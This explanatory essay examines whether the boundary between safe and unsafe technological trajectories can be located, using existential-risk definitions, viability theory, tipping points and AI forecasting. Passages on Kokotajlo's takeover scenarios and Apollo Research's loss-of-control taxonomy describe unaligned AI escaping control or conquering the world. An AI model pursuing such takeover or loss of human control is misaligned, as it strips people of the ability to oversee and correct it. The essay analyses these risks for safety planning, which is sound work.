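# The threshold between safe and unsafe technological trajectories, and whether it can be identified

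## What makes a technological trajectory safe or unsafe

A technological trajectory is the path that a society, or a single technology, follows over time. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that such a path can cross a threshold. A society can still correct its course before that point, but afterward disaster is likely or certain, even if daily life looks much the same. Most of the current debate concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but the idea is older. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted in *The Atlantic* that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, one of three things would occur before the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or the union of the world under one government with a monopoly of the major weapons. Ben Garfinkel put the passage on the opening slides of his 2023 talk, *Catastrophic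 Risks From Unsafe AI*. None of the three had happened by the end of the century, but that alone does not show whether the threshold Russell had in mind never existed or people were lucky enough not to cross it.

### States and trajectories

A society's state is its condition at one moment, while its trajectory includes what is already on the way, so a society in a good state can be on a bad trajectory. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a harsher version of global warming, in which greenhouse gases build up with little visible damage until temperatures suddenly shoot up. During the quiet phase, harvests and coastlines would look normal. But if the gases already in the air were enough to cause the later heat, and nobody had a way to remove them or cool the planet, the society would already be unable to avoid the harm.

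Conversely, catastrophe can still be avoidable when the world is about as dangerous as it has ever been, as it was one day in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts that American warships were dropping depth charges around a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact, and its crew did not know whether a world war had started. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

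Present damage is a poor measure of whether a technological trajectory is safe, because safety also depends on which processes are already running and what people could still do about them.

### Existential catastrophe

The worst outcome of a technological trajectory is an existential catastrophe, which *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord explains this loss as getting "locked into a bad set of futures". Humanity can go extinct, or it can survive in a terrible condition it cannot escape, either the permanent collapse of civilisation or a lasting dystopia with little or nothing of value in it.

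How permanent does the loss have to be? Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tests the definition on a world dictatorship that its opponents have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. If "potential" means the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship has destroyed nothing, because escape remains possible. Greaves thinks it should count as an existential catastrophe all the same. Her preferred measure is expected value, which is the value of all the possible futures averaged according to how probable they are. Simplified, her test for an event C is

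$$E - E_C > \alpha\,(E - E_X)$$

where $E$ is the expected value of the future as things stand, $E_C$ is what it would be if C happened, and $E_X$ is what it would be if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. The factor $\alpha$ is a large fraction; Greaves suggests 90% but would also accept 50%. With illustrative numbers, let the future be worth 100 now, and 0 after extinction or under a permanent dictatorship. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape back to 100 leaves an expected value of 1. The loss is 99, well over 90, and the dictatorship counts.

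Because someone has to choose $\alpha$, the concept's boundary is vague even for an observer who knows every probability. This vagueness matters little for the dictatorship, but it matters more for events that would destroy, say, half of the future's value. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, objects to sorting futures into two categories at all, partly because different groups may divide the future's resources between them, with mixed results. The objection is a good reason to be careful with the words "safe" and "unsafe", which are shorthand for the ends of a scale.

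In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world and AI technology makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows that it is permanent. Everyone else reasonably keeps hoping for a successful revolt. Greaves places the catastrophe at the takeover. If the public later learned the truth, that would be evidence of a catastrophe that had already occurred. People can therefore cross a boundary and live for generations with good reasons to think they haven't crossed it.

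### The vulnerable world hypothesis

None of this shows that technology leads to such a boundary, but Bostrom hypothesises that it does. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed blessings or moderate harms, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

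Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote. He imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough instead. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. No government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. A large population would probably include hundreds of people willing to destroy a city out of hatred, for extortion, or out of curiosity.

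The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this. It holds that continued technological development will at some point bring capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly its present state. In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone abhors. States also cannot reliably solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

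Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. This is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe, so a world could be vulnerable in his sense and still recover from the devastation.

Besides giving madmen easy weapons, a new technology could cause devastation in three other ways. It could make a nuclear first strike safe for the attacker, so that fear alone pushed ordinary governments to attack. It could give millions of people a small gain from an act that does a little damage, which would add up to ruin. Or it could carry a hidden flaw that nobody finds in time. Bostrom illustrates the last case with two calculations by American weapons scientists. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, they correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.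 Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. It was lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

The hypothesis is false if technology can develop as far as it will go, under weak policing, weak global governance and mixed motives, without ever making devastation extremely likely. This could happen if every very destructive invention turned out to be hard to build, for instance, or if defences always arrived in time. A technology that brought a 20% chance of devastation (an illustrative figure) and then became harmless would be dreadful, but it would not by itself make the hypothesis true, because the hypothesis requires devastation to become extremely likely.

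Evidence against the vulnerable world hypothesis is hard to find. The hypothesis does not specify the level of technology at which the danger comes, so a long run of harmless inventions does not rule out a black ball further down in the urn. If the world left the semi-anarchic condition as a precaution, we might never learn whether that had been necessary. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. That seems about right for a claim so hard to test, but it also means that we can't use the hypothesis to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe trajectories. In the basic urn model, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. Bostrom later allows the balls a texture that hints at their colour, and any attempt to steer technology depends on such hints.

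The hypothesis also does not imply doom, because it concerns only what happens by default. The general remedy Bostrom describes is much stronger preventive policing together with effective global governance. He sketches a society in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. He says almost nothing about the downsides, on the ground that they are well known. One is that the tags would be very useful to a permanent totalitarian regime kept in power by technology, which is among Greaves's standard examples of existential catastrophe. Measures meant to keep a society on the safe side of one threshold could therefore take it across another.

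### Two meanings of "unsafe world"

"We live in an unsafe world" can refer to a fixed fact that we don't know or to a condition that people create. In 1933, Leo Szilard did not know whether nuclear weapons would be easy to make. The laws of physics already determined the answer, and no policy could have changed it. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the danger came from arsenals that people had built and a confrontation that they had started and could end.

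The difficulty of alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, is the leading candidate for a fact about AI that is fixed regardless of what anyone believes. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Alex Bates considers the chance that alignment turns out to be easy the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. A race between companies that skip safety tests, by contrast, is a condition that people create and could reverse.

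A single probability can hide which of two quite different views of the future it is based on. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* mentions an investment strategist who told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by mid-century. The essay points out that such a figure measures someone's degree of belief given the evidence, though viewers take it for an estimate of how likely the event is.

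Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that someone gives even odds to two possibilities: alignment is so easy that catastrophe cannot happen, or so hard that building advanced AI always ends in one. In a second scenario, the same person knows exactly how hard alignment is, and each new generation of AI has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both scenarios give a 50% chance of surviving the first generation, but they differ once there is a second. In the first scenario, a society that survives one generation has learned that alignment is easy and will survive the next, so the overall chance of surviving both is still 50%. In the second, surviving one generation does not change the risk from the next, so the chance of surviving both is 25%.

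In the split picture, evidence is very useful. A trustworthy test of how hard alignment is would move the estimate close to 0 or close to 100%, and after bad news a society could refuse to build. Safety work would achieve nothing, because it is unnecessary in the safe world and fails in the other. In the coin-toss picture, further study of the difficulty would leave the estimate at 50%, but better engineering or a slower pace might lower it to 30%. Risk analysts call ignorance of a fixed fact epistemic uncertainty and chance within a known situation aleatoric uncertainty. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's research center CSET, brings these terms to the debate.

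Real estimates usually mix the two. *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, a draft essay, describes a person who gives 5% credence to a very dangerous model of the world, 70% to a middling one and 25% to a sceptical one in which the risk is one in a trillion. The person's overall risk estimate is 5.7%, but most of that comes from the very dangerous model, so it would be a mistake to read the figure as a small, steady hazard.

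*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI developer Anthropic, is an example of planning without knowing how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. It describes three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, the methods of 2023 were already largely sufficient, and extra work on catastrophic safety failures would matter less. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe was plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody could control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one, and the useful work would be to prove this and warn others.

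Garfinkel uses a similar division with different names. A "bumper" world is safe whatever people do, a "waterfall" world is doomed whatever they do, and in a "tightrope" world the outcome depends on their actions. He advises people who work on the risk to assume mostly that they are on the tightrope, even if that is not very probable, because only there can their effort change the outcome. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario is not quite a waterfall, because disaster follows only if people build the technology, and they may still be able to decide against it. Garfinkel's slides also count a world as a waterfall if the protections it needs are too extreme to be plausible. Which protections are plausible depends on politics, so the fixed fact about alignment does not alone determine which kind of world this is.

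Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. If so, we can't yet take reassurance from the split picture, in which survival reveals a safe world. If easy and hard alignment would both produce good test results today, those results don't change the odds of either. Anthropic concluded that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

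### Three kinds of boundary

Writers on the subject use "threshold" to mean several things. One is a point of no return, after which a specified group can no longer prevent an outcome with the means it has. Another is a tipping point, a value at which a small further change starts a self-sustaining process. A third is a drawn line, a limit that people set by rule or commitment, whether or not it matches the real boundary.

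A process may be past its tipping point while somebody still has the means to stop it, and people can draw a safety line far short of the danger or well beyond it. They know where they drew that line, but boundaries that nobody drew raise three questions: whether one exists, whether anyone can locate it beforehand if it does, and whether people in a society that had already crossed it could tell.

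## Points of no return and the means still available

A point of no return depends on what a particular group can still do with the means it has. Nobody can date one without specifying the outcome, the group and the means, and changing any of these can move the date or remove it.

### Inevitable collisions

Braking a car is a simple example. A car that travels at speed $v$ and slows at a steady rate $a$ stops after a distance

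$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), brakes that slow a car at 6 m/s² stop it in 75 m. Worn brakes that slow it at only 1.5 m/s² need 300 m. If a wall blocks the road and there is no room to turn, the point of no return is 75 m from the wall with good brakes and 300 m with worn ones. At 200 m, both cars are undamaged and moving at the same speed, but the one with worn brakes is certain to crash. A driver who takes a second to react needs another 30 m in either car, so the means available include the driver's alertness as well as the brakes.

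Roboticists call the second car's situation an inevitable collision state. In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama define this as a state from which a robot eventually hits an obstacle no matter what path it follows. The definition covers both moving and fixed obstacles and accounts for the robot's dynamics. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a robotic vehicle 2 m from a large wall at 100 km/h. By the formula above, the vehicle would have to brake at about 190 m/s², roughly twenty times the acceleration of gravity. At low speeds the region of inevitable collision is hardly larger than the obstacle, but it grows quickly with speed because doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance.

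Suppose the car with worn brakes is 200 m from the wall and a passenger can repair the brakes in four seconds (an illustrative figure). The car covers 120 m during the repair, which leaves 80 m. The repaired brakes need only 75 m to stop it, so the car is not yet past its point of no return at 200 m. If the repair took five seconds, only 50 m would be left, and the car would already be past that point. "The means it has" must therefore include whatever the group can still acquire in time, which is much harder to know for a society than for a car.

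### The viability kernel

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, which extends this reasoning to any system that people can partly control. Let $x$ be the state of the system and $u$ the control that people apply, so that the state changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x,u)$, and let $K$ be the set of states within the limits people want to respect. The viability kernel, which *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines in much the same way, is

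$$\mathrm{Viab}(K) = \{\,x_0 \in K : \text{some policy } u(\cdot) \text{ keeps } x(t) \in K \text{ for all } t \ge 0\,\}$$

The viability kernel contains every starting state from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits permanently. A system that starts inside the kernel can still break a limit if no one takes such a course. From a state outside the kernel, every course of action eventually breaks a limit, even if the system is well within all of them today.

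*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies the theory to a lake next to farmland. Pollution in the lake must stay below a maximum, and farming must stay above the minimum that farmers need to make a living. From some states that satisfy both limits, even the most severe control fails, and eventually either the lake becomes eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients) or farming becomes unsustainable. This result depends on the chosen parameters, limits and range of controls. If the farmers could live on less, or if someone found a way to clean the water, it would become possible to stay within both limits from some of these states.

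In the interior of the kernel, every control is acceptable for the time being. The choice of control matters only at the edge, where some actions keep the system inside and others let it leave. A society could therefore manage its lake carelessly for years without harm and learn very little about how far away the edge was.

Leaving the kernel is not necessarily permanent either. Being outside it means only that the system will break a limit at some point, and the system may recover later, as a eutrophic lake may. To call a catastrophe irreversible, we also need to know which states people can get back from.

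### Safe and unsafe regions

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) classified all the possible states of a managed system in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*. They had the Earth's climate and ecosystems in mind, and they explained the scheme with a boat on a river. The current represents the system's default course, and rowing represents management. The sunny part of the river represents acceptable living conditions, and the rest is dark. In some places the current is too strong to row against.

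The best places are the shelters, where the boat stays in the sun even if nobody rows. Heitzig and colleagues sort all states into five regions by what the crew can still achieve.

| Region | What the crew can still achieve |
|---|---|
| Upstream | Reach a shelter |
| Downstream | Reach a place where the boat can stay in the sun for ever, but only if the crew keeps rowing |
| Eddies | Return to the sun again and again, but never stay there |
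| Abysses | At best some time in the sun before permanent darkness |
| Trenches | Nothing, because the boat can never reach the sun again |

A society can move down this list by accident or on purpose, but it can never move back up. A society in miserable conditions can still have a route to lasting safety, and living conditions are good in some of the states from which safety can no longer be reached.

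This scheme has several points of no return, each for a different outcome. Once the boat leaves the upstream region, the crew can never rest again, though it may live well for as long as it rows. Heitzig and colleagues call this edge the "no-regrets" boundary. Their example of life beyond it is a "machine world" in which humanity controls nature down to the smallest detail and has changed the ecosystem so much that it can never give up that control. Once the boat leaves the downstream region, rowing can no longer keep it in the sun permanently. The edge of the abysses is closest to a point of no return for existential catastrophe, because beyond it the crew cannot avoid permanent darkness.

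Even a crew that can reach a shelter may face a hard choice. In what Heitzig and colleagues call a lake, the crew can stay in the sun by rowing for ever, or pass through the dark to reach a shelter. If it keeps rowing, a broken paddle could doom it. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that a rapid move to carbon-free energy might pose this dilemma if it lowered welfare in poorer countries for a time. A rule against all temporary harm would block the only route to a shelter.

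The classification also depends on what people count as acceptable. In a simple model of the carbon in the air, sea and land, Heitzig and colleagues let people halve the rate at which they normally take carbon from the land. With the limits they first choose, every state is upstream. If they instead required more carbon on land than the system holds when left to itself, the shelter and the whole upstream region would vanish, though the model's physics would be the same. Two people can therefore agree on every physical fact and still disagree about whether they have already crossed a boundary, because they want different things from the future. Heitzig and colleagues chose the model for its simplicity and describe their parameter values as quite arbitrary, so it can't be used to judge how safe the real climate is.

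### When success is a matter of chance

In these examples, an action either works or it doesn't. Heitzig and colleagues allow for small disturbances, but large uncertainties need separate treatment. One option is to use a robust viability kernel, which *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines as the set of states from which at least one strategy keeps the epidemic within its limit in every scenario considered. Adding scenarios can only shrink this kernel, and a single far-fetched one can empty it.

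The alternative is to replace "can be averted" with the best attainable probability of averting the outcome:

$$p^*(t) = \max_{\pi}\; P(\text{outcome averted} \mid \text{state at time } t,\ \text{policy } \pi)$$

Suppose again that the car is heading for the wall, but now it has good brakes and the road has a 90% chance of being dry and a 10% chance of being icy (illustrative figures). The car slows at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 1.5 m/s² on ice, and the driver cannot tell which it is until braking starts. More than 300 m from the wall, $p^*$ is 1. Between 300 m and 75 m it is 0.9, and closer than that it is zero. Someone who requires certainty of stopping would place the boundary at 300 m, while someone who requires only a chance of stopping would place it at 75 m.

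This probability describes what people could achieve, which may be far better than what they will achieve. A society might have a 95% chance of averting a disaster if it acted as well as it could, but a 30% chance on its present course. If the calculation already allows for everything people might learn or invent, $p^*$ stays level on average while they follow the best policy, and stays level or falls on average under any other. It can still rise through good luck, or because someone invents something the calculation left out.

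Whether a gradual loss of options contains a natural boundary depends on how $p^*$ falls. Here are two illustrative series, each with four yearly values:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Society B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Societies A and B lose almost the same amount over the whole period, 0.47 and 0.45 respectively, but nearly all of A's loss comes between the second and third years. People in A could disagree about how much risk is tolerable and still agree on when the situation became unsafe, because any cut-off between 0.50 and 0.94 puts the boundary between those two years.

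Society B loses 0.15 every year. With a cut-off of 0.9, it crosses the boundary between the first year and the second. A cut-off of 0.7 delays the crossing by a year, and one of 0.6 delays it by two. B has a boundary only if somebody picks a cut-off, and people with different tolerance for risk will pick different ones. Lacking a natural boundary doesn't make B any safer, since it loses fifteen times as much as A in the first year.

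"Point of no return" is a slight exaggeration even for A, which still has an even chance after the fall. A society that decided in the third year that it was doomed and stopped trying would give up that chance.

### When risk reducers lose their influence

*The date of AI Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) applies the idea of a point of no return to forecasts about AI. People planning a career in AI safety often want to know when an AI might take over the world. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that they need to know an earlier date, when the people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This could happen years before any AI has political control. A long course of study might therefore come too late to help, even for someone who finishes it well before the takeover.

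Kokotajlo gives three scenarios:

- Developers have built a superhuman AI agent and still keep it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other groups will soon build and release their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The AI may need years to conquer the world, but people have nothing to oppose it with except more unaligned AI.
- Weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy, and their capabilities improve much faster than the techniques for making them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow progress or keep AI out of positions of power.
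- AI is still not very capable, except at persuasion. Persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that governments and AI projects will not take the risk seriously. Or the risk reducers themselves have fallen apart as a community, or become worse at finding the truth.

Only the first of these needs a superhuman AI. In the other two, people could still physically switch the systems off but lack the agreement to do it. Some writers on AI risk call this a "soft" point of no return. One objection is that political will comes and goes, so its absence today does not show that it is gone for good. One answer is that the point has passed only when no independent will to govern AI remains and none can return. That answer is consistent, but it makes it much harder to prove that the point has passed, because somebody would have to show that no accident, election or change of government could bring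 the will back in time.

A loss of influence also isn't always bad. A group's influence is how much its best effort would raise the chance of averting disaster, compared with doing nothing. In what Garfinkel calls a "bumper" world, which is safe whatever people do, the chance is close to 100% either way, so the group has no influence. Kokotajlo clearly means the case in which influence disappears while the danger remains. Even then, the point of no return is specific to the group. A government may still be able to affect the outcome after independent researchers no longer can.

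In the comments under *The date of AI Takeover*, one reader objected that the post treats the point of no return as a feature of the world, when it is really a feature of somebody's plans. The reader's example is a 1 kg ball falling to the ground. We can't say when it becomes too late to stop the ball until we know what we have to stop it with. Suppose we have a net that can catch the ball as long as its momentum is below $X$ kg·m/s. (The comment puts this in terms of force, but its formula fits momentum.) The ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s every second, so the last moment to catch it comes $X/9.8$ seconds after its release. A net that can take 19.6 kg·m/s gives us two seconds, and one that is twice as strong gives us four. The reader says it would be odd to look up the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

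The same reader doubted that real influence ever disappears at an identifiable point. On a pessimistic view of alignment, people have been losing their chances for a long time. They lost some when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks did not discover natural selection. A single clear moment at which everything went wrong would therefore be surprising and need an explanation.

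Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He replied that he had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", a group or even a single person with some present influence over the future, and that he measures the loss against the influence this group has now. The group may have had much more influence five years ago, but by this measure the point of no return is still ahead, when most of the remaining influence will be gone. The original post had already allowed that the loss might be gradual and might have begun years ago.

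This reply keeps the concept useful for planning, but it has an odd consequence when influence declines steadily. Suppose a group's influence halves every year, and the point of no return comes when the group has lost nine tenths of its present influence. That date is a little over three years away. Recalculated a year later, when the group has half as much influence, the date is still a little over three years away, so it never arrives, however little influence remains. The group can use the date to decide whether to begin a five-year degree, but nobody can use it to say that the world has crossed a boundary.

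The objection about the net is correct, but it barely weakens the concept. Once we specify the net, the last moment to use it is a fact about the ball, and anyone who gets that moment wrong will fail to catch the ball. We do need to limit which means count, though. Another participant in the thread pointed out that in an extreme sense there is never a point of no return, because somebody "could" always type in the code of a safe superintelligence. Nobody knows that code, so the relevant means are those that people could find and carry out in the time they have.

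The doubt about whether there is a single identifiable moment is more serious. It amounts to a prediction that the real series looks like society B's rather than society A's, and neither the ball nor the three scenarios can show whether that is correct. The scenarios describe conditions after influence has been lost, and the loss could have been sudden or slow.

### A boundary that protective work can move

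The point of no return moves when the available means improve, as with a stronger net or better brakes. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), includes this possibility in its account of the AI safety problem. It assigns two quantities to each AI developer. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed so far, and the safety range is the most powerful AI it can build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith acknowledges that treating capability as a single quantity is a simplification.

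Safety progress extends the range, capability restraint holds back the frontier, and developers use risk evaluation to locate both. Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave partly covered with slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress) but only a weak flashlight to find it with (risk evaluation), so they have to stand still until they have cleared the way (restraint).

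Suppose a developer's frontier is at 60 on some scale of capability and its safety range ends at 70. If the frontier advances by 10 points a year and the range by 5, the frontier will reach the end of the range in two years. The developer could avoid this by doubling the pace of its safety work, halving the pace of its capability work, or combining smaller changes to both. A second developer whose frontier is also at 60 but whose range ends at 50 is already outside its range. No single level of capability is therefore safe for every developer, and a careful developer cannot make the world safe while a careless one is also at work.

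Carlsmith, too, treats the difficulty of alignment as a fixed fact, but thinks people can change how well they respond to it. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he looks more closely at capability restraint and states that he works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

This account is weak because the word "able" is ambiguous. One commenter on the 2025 essay pointed out that it could refer to the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right by the best current understanding, which no company of any size has ever done in a new field. Or it could refer to what the company can manage with its actual staff and internal coordination. These two readings may put the edge of the safety range in very different places. The second seems more useful for judging real danger, because safety measures prevent harm only if the company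 uses them.

Carlsmith also says that safety is a matter of degree, and that his account works with any fixed standard, such as a given probability of failure. Someone still has to choose that probability, as in society B. A developer that leaves the safety range has not necessarily passed a point of no return, because it may be lucky, or may notice in time and withdraw the system.

### Degrees of loss of control

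Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the Apollo Research report *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, sort cases in which people lose control of AI by two criteria, one of which is how much people could still do after a failure. They found that existing definitions differ on whether control can be regained. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. Two officials using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether people had lost control of an AI system, even if they agreed on what it had done.

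Stix and colleagues took twelve concrete scenarios from the literature and rated each for severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is the difficulty of interrupting the harm once it has started, so it turns "no return" from a yes-or-no matter into a scale. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. The harm stays below the economic threshold that the US government uses to identify national-level events.
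- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

In Stix and colleagues' taxonomy of loss of control, only strict loss of control lies beyond a point of no return for humanity as a whole. They say the boundaries between the degrees are inexact. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, which makes the taxonomy of little help with a slow loss of influence in which no single event stands out.

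Stix and colleagues use another term, "state of vulnerability", for the condition that precedes any loss of control. In this state, advanced AI systems have enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could acquire them on their own, and only a trigger is missing, which could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They think that society will probably reach this state unless it manages the pressure to give AI more access, and that it would then be highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't quantify the risk. If society does reach this state, they recommend holding it in "perennial suspension" with monitoring, technical controls and emergency plans.

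In Heitzig's terms, this is a boat that stays in the sun only while the crew rows. If people could still take the permissions back, a shelter may be within reach. If the economy had come to depend on them, the crew might have to row forever. If chance played no part, that would be enough, and the state would belong to the viability kernel. But if the precautions have an illustrative 1% chance of failing disastrously each year, they have only about a 37% chance of lasting a century and no chance of lasting forever. To stay safe indefinitely, the crew would have to keep reducing the yearly risk. If it started at 1% and halved every decade, the chance that the precautions never fail would be about 82%.

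## Tipping points and self-sustaining AI progress

A tipping point depends on how a process feeds itself, whereas a point of no return does not. In the simplest cases, one event directly causes more events of the same kind. An infected person infects other people, and a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms.

### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of new events that each event directly causes. A single starting event causes $k$ others on average, those cause $k^2$ between them, and so on. If $k$ is below 1, the expected total, including the starting event, is

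$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

The expected total is 2 events at $k = 0.5$, 10 at $k = 0.9$ and 100 at $k = 0.99$. Raising $k$ from 0.89 to 0.90 adds about one event, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds fifty. At $k = 1$ the expected total has no limit, and above 1 each generation is on average larger than the one before. A small change in $k$ from just below 1 to just above it therefore has a large effect. After a thousand generations, a process with $k = 0.99$ has almost certainly died out, while one with $k = 1.01$ has an expected 21,000 events in the thousandth generation alone.

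The growth continues only while $k$ stays above 1, and $k$ rarely stays there forever. An epidemic, for instance, runs out of people to infect. So we can tell from the value of $k$ today whether growth is sustaining itself, but not how far it will go.

### Chicago Pile-1

In late 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a football stadium at the University of Chicago. They stacked layers of graphite blocks, many with lumps of uranium inside. Graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium atoms. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so $k$, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, rose a little with each layer. The team wanted to predict the layer at which $k$ would reach 1.

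Uranium atoms occasionally split on their own, so the pile always contained a few neutrons. The pile multiplied their number by roughly $1/(1-k)$, and a counter measured the result. One divided by the count is therefore roughly proportional to $1-k$ and falls to zero as $k$ approaches 1. Suppose the counter shows 100 neutrons a minute at layer 20, 125 at layer 30 and 167 at layer 40 (illustrative figures). The limit is hard to see in these counts, but their inverses, 0.010, 0.008 and 0.006, lie on a straight line that reaches zero at layer 70.

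Fermi's own graph, which corrected for the changing size of the pile, put the critical point at about the 56th layer. The team stopped at the 57th, on the night of 1 December. Cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept $k$ below 1 while they worked. The next day, Fermi had a colleague pull the last control rod out a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. In the afternoon, after one more pull, it kept rising. $k$ was about 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled roughly every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for a while, then had the team put the rods back in, which stopped the reaction.

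Two minutes is a surprisingly long doubling time for a nuclear chain reaction. In a graphite pile, a generation of neutrons lasts about a thousandth of a second, so at $k = 1.0006$ their number should double in little more than a second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons are released late, some of them many seconds after the atom has split. Without these delayed neutrons, $k$ would have been just below 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If $k$ had risen above about 1.0065, the delayed neutrons would no longer have limited its growth.

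Fermi's team could locate the boundary in advance because they already had a theory connecting the neutron count to $k$ and could measure the count directly. They also approached the boundary in small steps that they could undo by putting the cadmium back or taking a layer off. If they had gone slightly too far, the delayed neutrons would have given them time to react.

### When AI does the research

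AI research may have a similar threshold. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that companies disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. The computer scientist John Thickstun told reporters that a mild form had been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. Such feedback doesn't show that progress can sustain itself, just as a pile with $k = 0.5$ multiplies neutrons without sustaining a reaction.

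Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) isolates one feedback loop by supposing that AI does all the research while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Progress then has to come from software, which here includes algorithms, training methods and data. Software is the first concern because developers can use a better program almost immediately, whereas new chips require factories.

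Let $r$ be the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To double the software once, researchers have to multiply all the effort so far by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the last. But after each doubling the AI workforce can also do twice as much research per month. If $T_n$ is the time that doubling number $n$ takes, then

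$$T_{n+1} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}\,T_n = 2^{\,1/r-1}\,T_n$$

The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes 12 months, which is an illustrative figure.

| $r$ | First four doublings, in months | Total for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | About 41 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | About 110 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No finite total |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | No finite total |

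When $r$ is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the research, and progress speeds up. Software still improves when $r$ is below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The tipping point is therefore $r = 1$, and as with $k$, a small change in $r$ near this value determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

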